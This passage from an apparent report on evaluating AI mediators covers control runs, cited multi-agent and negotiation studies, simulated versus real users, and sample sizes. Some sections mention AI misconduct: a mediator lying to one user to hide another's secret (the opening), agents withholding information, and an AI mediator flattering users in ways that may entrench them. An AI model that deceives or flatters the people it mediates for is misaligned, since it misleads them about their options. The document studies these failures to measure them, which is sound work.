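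A leak detector would not flag an answer that gives the wrong street, since it reveals nothing. A mediator could also protect Ana's secret by falsely telling Ben that she has a meeting at work. The privacy rules in AgentSocialBench may encourage such answers, because they require agents to deflect questions without revealing that they are withholding anything. A benchmark that includes the true state of the world can check the mediator's factual claims against it and count false statements separately from leaks and over-refusals.

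## Finding out why an agent scored low

An assistant that scores 0.56 in a mediator test may have asked Ana and Ben the wrong questions, misread their answers or miscalculated. It may have found good flights but failed to persuade both friends to accept them, or not tried to. The simulated Ben may also have forgotten his interview. Better instructions could improve the questions and a calculator could fix the arithmetic, but no change to the assistant will help if the simulated Ben caused the low score.

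A builder can separate these causes by running the same games again with parts of the assistant's job removed.

### Four versions of the same game

| Run | What the assistant gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Every fact and its value in points | Choose the flights |
| Finished transcript | Both chats, up to the final proposal | Work out what the users want, then choose |
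| Scripted truthful users | Its normal starting information | Ask, work out the answers and choose |
| Model-played users | Its normal starting information | All of this, and win the consent of less predictable users |

In the first run, the assistant reads that Ana loses 8 points for missing the hospital appointment. In the second, it reads only what Ana wrote about Friday morning, as in the last version of DialOp's prompted self-play. The builder should run a solver on the facts in each transcript, because the solver's score is the highest any reader could achieve with those facts.

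In the third run, a program stores each user's facts as fixed sentences. A language model can match the assistant's question to a fact, but the program supplies the answer, so the user never forgets or invents anything. These users accept any joint proposal that is at least as good as their outside option. The fourth run is the ordinary benchmark. Muses-Bench uses a shorter version of this sequence that compares full and partial disclosure, where full disclosure removes only the need to ask.

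### Reading an invented set of scores

The scores below are invented and use the range-normalised scale, on which the best possible agreement scores 1.

| Run | Invented score | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.96 | 0.04 (from 1) |
| Finished transcript | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Scripted truthful users | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Model-played users | 0.56 | 0.14 |

On a simple reading, the assistant loses 0.04 through poor calculation, 0.08 through misreading the users, 0.18 through asking poor questions, and the remaining 0.14 through dealing with less cooperative users. Its questions look like the best thing to improve.

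The last drop has several possible causes. Suppose that 20% of the conversations with model-played users end without agreement and score 0, and the rest average 0.70. Since 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, the failed conversations could explain the whole drop, unless they happened in the harder games. If the other games averaged 0.75 with scripted users, the agreements also got worse. The builder should then read the failed conversations. The simulator is probably at fault if Ben turned down flights that were better for him than staying at home, while the assistant is probably at fault if it kept offering him flights that were worse than staying at home.

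The other drops can mislead too. A transcript from a skilled human assistant may already narrow the choice to two flights, which makes the second run easy. The 0.18 drop would then reflect some poor reading as well as poor questions. To check, the builder can run the solver on the assistant's own chats with the scripted users. If the solver also scores about 0.70, the assistant never learnt enough, but if it scores 0.90, the assistant had the facts and failed to use them.

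The size of a drop also depends on the assistant's other faults. An assistant that always picks the cheapest flights will score the same however well it asks questions, until someone fixes how it chooses. If the no-questions baseline were 0.68, the assistant's questions to the scripted users would have gained it almost nothing.

The table has no row for an agent's unwillingness to try. Checking for this requires a separate test, in which the builder changes the agent's reasons to try while keeping the task the same.

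### A fair comparison with full information

The first run can remove more than the builder intended. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 180 tasks in which copies of one model each saw part of the facts and shared a single reward. They compared these teams with one agent that received all the facts and decided at once. They switched off the models' internal reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

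In one kind of task, two agents plan a dinner. Each knows one guest's ratings of the dishes and roughly half of the ingredients. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7% of the maximum as a single agent with all the facts and 95.6% as a pair, so having to talk made almost no difference. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6% alone but 12.1% as a pair. Only 13% of that pair's conversations produced a valid menu, meaning one the kitchen could make, and those menus averaged about 90% of the maximum. The pair therefore scored low because it usually failed to produce a valid menu, not because it chose poor dishes.

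When three agents had to divide ten jobs among themselves within limits on time and other resources, however, three of the seven models did worse with all the facts than as a team with the facts divided among its members. To find out why, Wang and colleagues tested four models, including two of those three, in a version where every agent had all the facts and the team still discussed the plan.

| Model | Divided facts, discussion | All facts, one agent, one attempt | All facts, discussion |
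|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Between the first column and the second, the agent gains the missing facts but loses the discussion. For GLM-4.7, gaining the facts raised the score by about 19 points and losing the discussion lowered it by about 21, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Someone who saw only these two columns would wrongly conclude that GLM-4.7 had no trouble sharing information.

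Each figure comes from 60 tasks, so chance could easily explain why GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did worse in the second column than in the first. GLM-4.7's 21-point gain from discussion is about three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

One failed case shows how discussion helps. A single agent with all the facts worked out that a kitchen worker would need seven hours for three jobs and had only six, but still assigned the worker all three. In the team version, the other agents rejected plans that broke the limits.

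For a mediator, the "everything" run should therefore allow as many attempts and as much checking time as the full game. Users can also correct a mediator's mistakes by rejecting its proposals, so the builder should score the first joint proposal as well as the final agreement. The main difference from mediation is that the agents in these tasks all want the same thing. No one has to persuade them to accept a worse job for the good of the team, whereas a mediator might have to persuade Ben to give up his morning flight.

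### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Wang and colleagues also ran their tasks with a solver that the agents could use. The solver calculates the best plan from the agent's current beliefs about the situation. The value of that plan therefore measures how good the beliefs are, and the gap in value between the plan and the final decision measures how much the agent lost afterwards.

| Model and task | Solver's last plan | Final decision | Decisions that matched the solver's plan |
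|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, dividing jobs | 96.7 | 76.1 | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, dividing jobs | 78.1 | 64.4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1, dinner | 94.2 | 93.1 | 86% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, dinner | 42.3 | 25.3 | 28% |

When dividing jobs, the copies of GPT-5.1 exchanged nearly all the information they needed, but they lost 20 points because they used their own plan instead of the solver's. Even a perfect calculation from Qwen3-Next-80B's beliefs would have scored only 42.3, so better communication would help that model, but it would do little for GPT-5.1.

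A mediator test can use the same method. At the end of a conversation, the software copies both chats and, in the copy, asks the assistant to fill in a form with what each flight and event is worth to each user. A solver then picks the best flights according to the form. The test should use a copy because filling in the form might make the assistant think more carefully than usual.

The form shows what the assistant believes, but not what it could reasonably have believed given what the users told it. TERMS-Bench, a price-haggling test by Zhang and colleagues, lets researchers tell the two apart. Its simulated counterpart has a hidden type, which consists of its price limit, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Because the researchers know the rules the counterpart follows, they can calculate how likely each type is after every round.

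They ran some agents in three versions of the game. In the first, the agent had to infer the type from offers and messages. In the second, it received the exact probabilities. In the third, it was told the true type. If $U^*$ is the average profit of the calculated reference policy, and the other terms are the agent's average profit in each version, the gap splits into three parts:

$$U^* - U_{\text{normal}} = (U_{\text{probabilities}} - U_{\text{normal}}) + (U_{\text{type}} - U_{\text{probabilities}}) + (U^* - U_{\text{type}}).$$

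The first part comes from poor inference, the second from uncertainty the evidence had not resolved, and the third from failure to act well even with full knowledge. The table gives each part as a share of the model's own gap.

| Model | Poor inference | Unresolved uncertainty | Poor action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
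| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, had a much larger gap than the others. It played badly even when it knew everything, so difficulty reading people was not its main problem. Claude Opus 4.7 has a negative share because it earned more than the reference policy once it knew the type. The researchers calculated that policy on a simplified grid of values, so the shares are approximate.

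The middle column does not show a fault in the agent, because even an agent that drew every possible conclusion from the offers would not have known the type. In a mediator test, though, the assistant can usually reduce its uncertainty by asking another question, so a large middle share may mean that it asked too few questions or the wrong ones. To calculate these shares for two users, the builder needs scripted users who choose their answers from a fixed set by known rules, because nobody can work out the exact probabilities for free conversation.

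Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee good results either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but captured only a middling share of the available gain. All 13 also earned less when the counterpart's messages contained real clues to its stance than when the messages were bland. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. A mediator could likewise concede too much to whichever user writes more warmly or forcefully.

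In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) examined this gap between knowing and acting in more detail. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery. Software gave each side random priorities. In some conditions, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A score of 1 means a side got its ideal contract.

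| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

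The agents had understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the statements about the seller's priorities in an informed buyer's private reasoning were correct. But sellers tended to use such knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. Final prices differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and deals where the buyer did. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than either side's priorities did.

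The researchers then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not bring the deals any closer to efficiency. The agents could write down a sensible exchange but did not follow it in later turns.

The study measures whether knowledge helps the side that has it, but a mediator is trying to find a good agreement for both users. Another result from the same experiments is more relevant to that aim. When both sides had the lists, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053. Knowing both users' priorities may therefore help a mediator find better agreements, even if that knowledge is of little use to a negotiator bargaining for one side.

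An assistant's correct summary of what Ana and Ben want is weak evidence that its proposals depend on that summary. A builder can test this by changing one fact, such as moving Ana's appointment from the morning to the evening, and running the game again. If the summary changes but the proposed flights don't, the problem is in how the assistant uses what it has inferred. The builder can also vary the first fare the assistant sees to check whether it merely adjusts from that figure.

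### Unable or unwilling

None of these runs shows whether an agent is trying. Yadav and colleagues, who automated either the asking or the sharing in their game for ten copies of a model, also changed the agents' reasons to share. In one version, an agent earned $1,000 for each piece of information it sent, a tenth of the value of a task. In another, they explicitly instructed the agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit each task as soon as it was ready.

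The best possible play completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 in the ordinary game, 63 with the explicit steps and 100 with the payment. A small payment doesn't make a model more capable, so the higher score with the payment supports the view that o3 had been holding back.

Reluctance to share doesn't explain why o3 left its own ready tasks unsubmitted. With the payment, it answered 69% of requests instead of 60%, but the share of its ready tasks that it submitted rose much more, from 45% to 77%. In the run where software answered every request, o3 submitted all of its ready tasks, so requests from others may have distracted it as well as giving it a chance to withhold information.

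Overload is an even more likely explanation for o3-mini. It submitted 61% of its ready tasks when software sent out every possible request, down from 95%. Automating one side of an exchange can make the other side harder, so the builder has to check for this before calling an agent uncooperative.

GPT-5-mini is hard to place in either group. It scored 19% of the maximum when it only had to share and 95% when it only had to ask and submit, which suggests it was unwilling to share. But the explicit steps raised it from 79 tasks to 157, while the payment raised it only to 137. It may have been willing to share but not realised that it was supposed to send things without getting something back.

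A mediator test can automate either half of the job, gathering information or making proposals. In one run, software asks both users a standard list of questions, and the assistant only has to use the answers. In another, the assistant asks the questions, and a solver turns what it learns into proposals. To check whether low effort explains the score, the builder can add one line to the instructions, such as "consult both users before proposing anything". If the score jumps, the assistant already had the ability, but it either didn't try or misunderstood the task.

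The game of Yadav and colleagues differs from mediation because nobody in it had a good reason to withhold information. A mediator that doesn't tell Ben about the hospital is doing its job. The builder should therefore count a fact as withheld only if it is on the list of what the other user needs to know.

### Changing the partner

The last possible cause of a low score is whoever the agent is talking to. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone with a complete map, then alone with two copies of the map, each hiding half of the squares. Finally, two instances of the model received one half-hidden map each and had to agree on every move. Each setting had 100 attempts, and the score was the share of the shortest route that the agents covered.

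The middle setting makes the design useful because the agent has two half-maps and no partner, so if it fails, it has trouble combining information. About a third of the models did significantly worse there than with the complete map. Nearly all of them did even worse when they had to talk to a copy of themselves.

Some of the trouble arose because the partners didn't agree on what words meant. One copy of Grok 3 gave the row before the column without saying so, and the other read the coordinates in the opposite order, so they discussed two different squares. Two users in separate chats could create the same problem by using "Friday evening" for different hours, and only the mediator could notice.

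Davidson and colleagues also paired different models. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini began with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 tended to copy its style and plan one step at a time.

One way to find when a conversation goes wrong is to keep the first few turns and replace one of the models for the rest. In one experiment, a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The later o3 joined a conversation between the weaker copies, the less it helped. In prompted self-play, a similar method, models continue a conversation that humans began.

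A builder can use this method on a mediator's two chats by saving both transcripts at several points and having a stronger assistant finish the game from each point. If the stronger assistant does well from turn 4 but not from turn 10, something that happened between those turns caused the low score. Perhaps the first assistant annoyed Ben or told him something false.

To separate the mediator's effect on the score from the users', the builder can pair two mediators with two user simulators and run all four combinations. If both mediators do worse with the second simulator, that simulator is either harder to work with or faulty. If only one does worse, that mediator has trouble with those users. The maze players in Davidson and colleagues' study were equal partners with one goal, so the gap found there is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a mediator.

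Their study also shows that scoring errors can lower an agent's score. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 paired together scored only 0.48, although the model did well with some other partners. Sometimes the copies had split up to explore the maze separately, which the instructions arguably allowed but the scoring software couldn't handle. GPT-5's few failures on these mazes also came from errors in reading its answers. Before running any controls, a builder should read a sample of the lowest-scoring conversations.

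### How many games

All of these comparisons depend on differences between averages, and small differences need many games. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, meaning that a typical game falls about that far from the average. A builder wants to detect a true difference of 0.05 between two models. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test reports a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists, and finds a real one of this size in 80% of cases. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference, the number of games for each model is

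$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.0625}{0.0025} = 392.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many games. Wang and colleagues used 60 games per model for each kind of task, and with that many the same test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more.

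This calculation assumes that each model plays different games. A model that happens to get easier games will look better. If both models play the same games, the builder can subtract one score from the other in each game, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method, called paired analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

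The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores on the same games. The variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the number of games becomes

$$n = 392(1-\rho).$$

If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, 196 games are enough, and if the correlation is 0.8, about 78 are enough. If the games that are hard for one model are no more likely to be hard for the other, the correlation is zero and pairing does not reduce the number of games needed.

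For agents to play the same games, they need to share more than the same flights. Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same price limits, hidden types, opening roles and streams of random numbers. A mediator test can do this with scripted users. With model-played users, the conversations diverge once the assistants write different things, so the correlation between their scores will usually be lower. The four control runs should also use the same games, because each drop is a difference between two averages. Without pairing, confirming even the invented drop of 0.08 would take about 153 games in each run.

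Repeating a game is not the same as adding a new one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore treats all the attempts at one game as a group when it estimates the margin of error. Suppose that the standard deviation of 0.25 combines a spread of 0.20 between games and 0.15 between attempts at the same game. If a model plays 100 games four times each, the standard error of its average is

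$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{100} + \frac{0.15^2}{400}} = 0.021.$$

Treating the 400 conversations as 400 separate games would give 0.25/√400, or 0.0125, which is about 40% too small.

Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison. If each game is equally hard for both models, the correlation between their scores in this example is 0.64, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 141 games played once. Playing about 35 games four times each would work as well and take the same number of conversations. This can be worthwhile when people have to write each scenario by hand. When software generates the games, as in DialOp, new games are safer because two models rarely have difficulty with exactly the same games.

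## From simulated users to real people

A builder who needs several hundred games for each comparison will usually have software play Ana and Ben. The scores then measure how well the mediator works with that software, and people may behave differently.

### Scripts, models and people

| Who plays the users | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script | Time to write it, then almost nothing per game | Exact on the users' side | Low, because the answers are fixed |
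| A language model | Model calls on every turn | Partial, because the wording changes each time | Fluent, but with habits that people lack |
| People | Payment, recruitment, and two people online at once | Low, because nobody can replay a game without remembering it | High, although motives may be artificial |

Users played by a model can also become unavailable when the model is retired, whereas a script will still run in ten years. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 in a study described below, but Anthropic had already retired it.

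Testing with real people may cost less than builders expect. In a trial by Yang and Nyarko, each participant received $3 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to $3 more. At that rate, the earlier example of two mediators with 392 games each would need 1,568 people and between $4,704 and $9,408 in payments, plus fees. A research group can afford one such test, but not a new one after every change to a prompt.

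People playing a role are not fully realistic either, because someone who only pretends to have a hospital appointment loses nothing by missing it.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Two studies measured the difference on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop, such as changing a booking or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer, and software checks whether the company's records are correct at the end.

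For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three separate groups each covering every task. An agent based on GPT-5.2 served these people and then 31 simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and the highest among them was 77.8%.

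The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real ones, and quicker to try another approach when something went wrong.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Some simulated users also gave too much information at once. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 details, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return and leave the agent to ask for the rest.

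Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four cover how customers talk and react, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers how customers rate it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Style accounts for about 7 points of this 16.7-point gap, and the agent's success rate for only 0.6. A simulator can therefore sound quite unlike a person and still produce roughly the right success rate. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, however, the agent's success rate at a given level of difficulty differed from its rate with people by an average of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

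More capable models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and instructions may not fix the problem. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human customers also disagreed with the software's ratings of their conversations. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of τ-bench's checks are faulty, but a customer may also not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. A mediator's users can miss mistakes in a similar way, because neither can read the other's chat.

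### Errors that cancel out

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only the shop tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was always the agent. On the full set of 115 tasks, it succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so changing only the simulator changed the score by almost 9 points.

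For the comparison with people, they ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate across these 18 tasks is 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The overall gap is small, but the gaps at individual levels of difficulty averaged 15.1 points. With people, the success rate was 30.8% on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% on those that had succeeded three times out of five.

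Part of this pattern comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task still fails it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and after five failures its measured success rate can only stay the same or rise with people. This selection effect can't easily explain the shortfall on the tasks in the middle, although there were only three of those.

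The results by dialect are more worrying. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, which almost matches the rate in simulation, but in only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. A benchmark with one kind of simulated user would not reveal this difference.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A builder who studies only simulated failures may spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little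 on helping it cope with confused users.

Both studies compared people with simulators using a fixed agent, so they show that simulation can give the wrong score, but not that it ranks agents in the wrong order. If polite, talkative simulated users raise every agent's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same.

### What may change with two users

τ-bench has one customer, who wants one thing from a company. With two users, the same habits could distort the results more.

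Unrealistic simulated users can distort results more for a mediator than for an agent with one user. Suppose, as an invented example, that a simulated user volunteers the decisive private fact in 90% of games and a real user does so in 60%. A single-user agent that never asks questions would learn the fact 30 percentage points more often in simulation. A mediator needs such a fact from each user. If the two users act independently, it would learn both facts without asking in 81% of simulated games and 36% of real ones, a difference of 45 points. A joint proposal also needs both users to accept, so the agreement rate can be far too high even if each simulated user is only a little too easy to please.

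Two simulated users also tend to resemble each other, because the same model usually plays both. Real users often differ more in how they write. Ana might write long, clear messages while Ben sends three-word replies in a dialect that the mediator handles less well. In customer service, Ben would get worse help. In mediation, Ana might get the better flight because of this difference, and the total score could still look good. Builders can test for this effect by giving the two simulated users different styles, then swapping the styles while keeping the facts the same.

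Simulated users could also make a mediator score lower than it would with real people. Human users apparently helped GPT-3 recover from some of its mistakes in DialOp, and a weaker simulator lowered the scores in Muses-Bench. Simulated users told to bargain are not especially candid either, as the price negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed. A builder should therefore measure the habits that matter in the task, such as how many private facts users volunteer before the mediator asks and how many proposals they reject before accepting one. For the flight task, DialOp's 162 human conversations could provide figures for comparison.

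### A mediator that arrives after the deal

Yang and Nyarko ran a trial that closely resembles a mediator benchmark, with two real people, private interviews and a joint proposal. The mediator joined only after the two sides had made a deal. Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation, proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

The trial took place in January 2026 with 344 Americans recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They negotiated by text and could make binding offers. Each participant's bonus depended on how good the final agreement was for them, and the instructions explained that both could earn a high bonus.

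Half the experiment ended there. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had their agreement and the negotiation transcript, but not their confidential instructions, so it received private facts only if participants typed or pasted them. A second copy of the model used both interviews to write a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both people privately accepted it.

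Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%), one accepted in nine pairs, and neither accepted in the remaining pair. Participants with a mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those without one. This difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11) is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants with a mediator also rated their agreements as fairer (5.55 vs. 4.84).

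The price, typically $2,500, stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and fell in two. The model instead added terms that people had left out. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained anything besides a price, while all the proposals did. In 70 proposals, the new terms covered the closing date or the method of payment, and in 65 they covered who would transfer the domain and pay the fees.

### Why disclosure is safer once a deal stands

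Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed on €55 for her bicycle. Ben needs it by Saturday for a cycling trip, but he didn't say so while they haggled because Ana could have held out for more. Ana also kept quiet about wanting the bicycle out of her hallway as soon as possible, since Ben could have used that to offer less.

Once the price is fixed, revealing either fact can't change it without the other person's consent. If they both tell the mediator, it can propose a handover on Friday. Either of them can reject a bad proposal and keep the original deal, so a user who discloses something risks much less than before.

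Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer would like best, and that location was sometimes also the least expensive for them to serve. Telling the buyer before the auction could lower the price. Only 42% of bidders recommended the location when asked before the auction, while 94% of winners did afterward.

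The protection covers only facts that could have affected the terms already settled, and a new term can create a new conflict. Ben might pretend that a Friday handover is inconvenient and ask for €10 off in return. Fey and Ramsay's result would then apply again: a mediator who only carries information cannot remove the incentive to lie. People who expect to deal with each other repeatedly also have reason to be careful, because revealing a deadline today may weaken their position next time.

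People who know that a mediator is coming might also leave easy issues for later, or bargain harder over the price because the relationship can be repaired afterwards. Participants in the trial did know, because the instructions mentioned the AI before they began negotiating. A benchmark could account for this by running each bicycle game twice, once with a mediator present from the start and once with a mediator that enters after the price is settled.

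### What acceptance proves

Participants in the trial had some money at stake each time they were asked to accept a new agreement, and they could refuse without penalty. They accepted 139 of 150 times. This is good evidence that they preferred the new agreement at that moment, or at least did not mind it.

Yang and Nyarko go further and conclude that the model routinely found agreements that made at least one person better off and nobody worse off. That follows only if people judged the new terms correctly. The trial assigned no point values to the terms, so nobody can check whether an agreement was really worth more, or how close it came to the best one available.

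People may also accept a proposal because an AI recommends it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly selected which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. Because the selection was random, merit alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate. Yang and Nyarko also told their participants that the system looked for "win-win improvements", which may have encouraged them to say yes.

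The interviews provide some evidence that participants did not simply go along with the model's suggestions. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, often enough to suggest that the model was raising it, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a position clearly wanted it. However, it is easier to decline one suggestion in a chat than to reject a finished agreement.

Older trials of post-settlement mediation look far less successful. In one study of the Inspire negotiation software, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deal could be improved for both sides (13%) ended up with a better one. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Yang and Nyarko's, because the Inspire researchers knew what each term was worth and counted real improvements, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. Inspire users also had to reopen the negotiation themselves, which took more effort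 than accepting a finished proposal.

The rise in satisfaction is also hard to attribute. People without a mediator were not interviewed, so some of the effect may come from three minutes of attention. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest a comparison group that does some other activity after the negotiation. A baseline in which the model writes proposals from the original deal alone would be even more useful. Payment dates and transfer fees belong in almost any contract for a web domain, so a model might be able to add them without asking anyone. If people accepted those proposals just as often, the private interviews would have contributed little.

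### Mediating an angry dispute

In the web domain trial, the two sides had already reached a deal on friendly terms. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a mediator in a dispute. A buyer believes an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, which was meant for a sick nephew, and the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

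The 164 sellers were people, but GPT-4o always played the buyer. A third of the disputes had no mediator, a third had a human mediator, and a third had an AI mediator. In the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided when to intervene and GPT-5 wrote the messages. Everyone shared a single chat. The sellers divided 100 points among the issues according to their own priorities. The mediator could see how many points each side gave each issue, so it did not have to find out what either side wanted.

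| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a drop from 54.2% to 47.3% would take about 800 disputes in each group.

The clearest effect was on mood. Another model rated the sellers' messages for emotion, and the average level of negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 afterwards. It did not fall significantly with human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. The rating combined anger, fear and sadness, but the model's ratings correlated moderately with people's only for anger (0.58). They hardly correlated for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), so it is safest to read the finding as one about anger.

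The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had different priorities, so that trading could help both, their combined score tended to be higher with the AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were untrained people recruited online, so the comparison does not show how the AI would do against a professional.

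Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their priorities again after the dispute, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. Some sellers had probably changed their minds about what mattered, and others may never have been sure. A deal that scores well under the first ranking may therefore score poorly under the second.

### Preparing one side for a negotiation

Professional mediators often talk to each side alone before a joint meeting. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI system with professional mediators in this private conversation. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to a system based on GPT-4o for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator.

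Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a person. The AI was better at estimating the students' preferences, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. This is encouraging for the part of a mediator's job that involves finding out what people want.

But the AI was also too agreeable. About 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, almost twice the human rate of 18.9%. Students who talked to the AI came to see the three issues as slightly more important on average (+0.20), while those who talked to a person came to see them as less important (−0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a sign of entrenchment. In a second study with 22 students, they told the AI to challenge vague answers and affirm less, which lowered its affirmation rate to 16.8%. Trust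 no longer rose significantly, though this may mean little with so few students.

The groups are too small to prove that flattery hardens people's positions, and no negotiation followed, so nobody knows whether the preparation helped. If flattery does have this effect, a mediator could privately tell Ana that her wishes are perfectly reasonable and tell Ben the same about his, leaving both less willing to compromise. Neither would know what the other had been told. Simulated users may not respond to praise as people do, so a benchmark that relies on them could miss the problem.

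### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents learn people's tastes when the result has a small but real consequence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then traded on each person's behalf in an open market to get them a good summer read.

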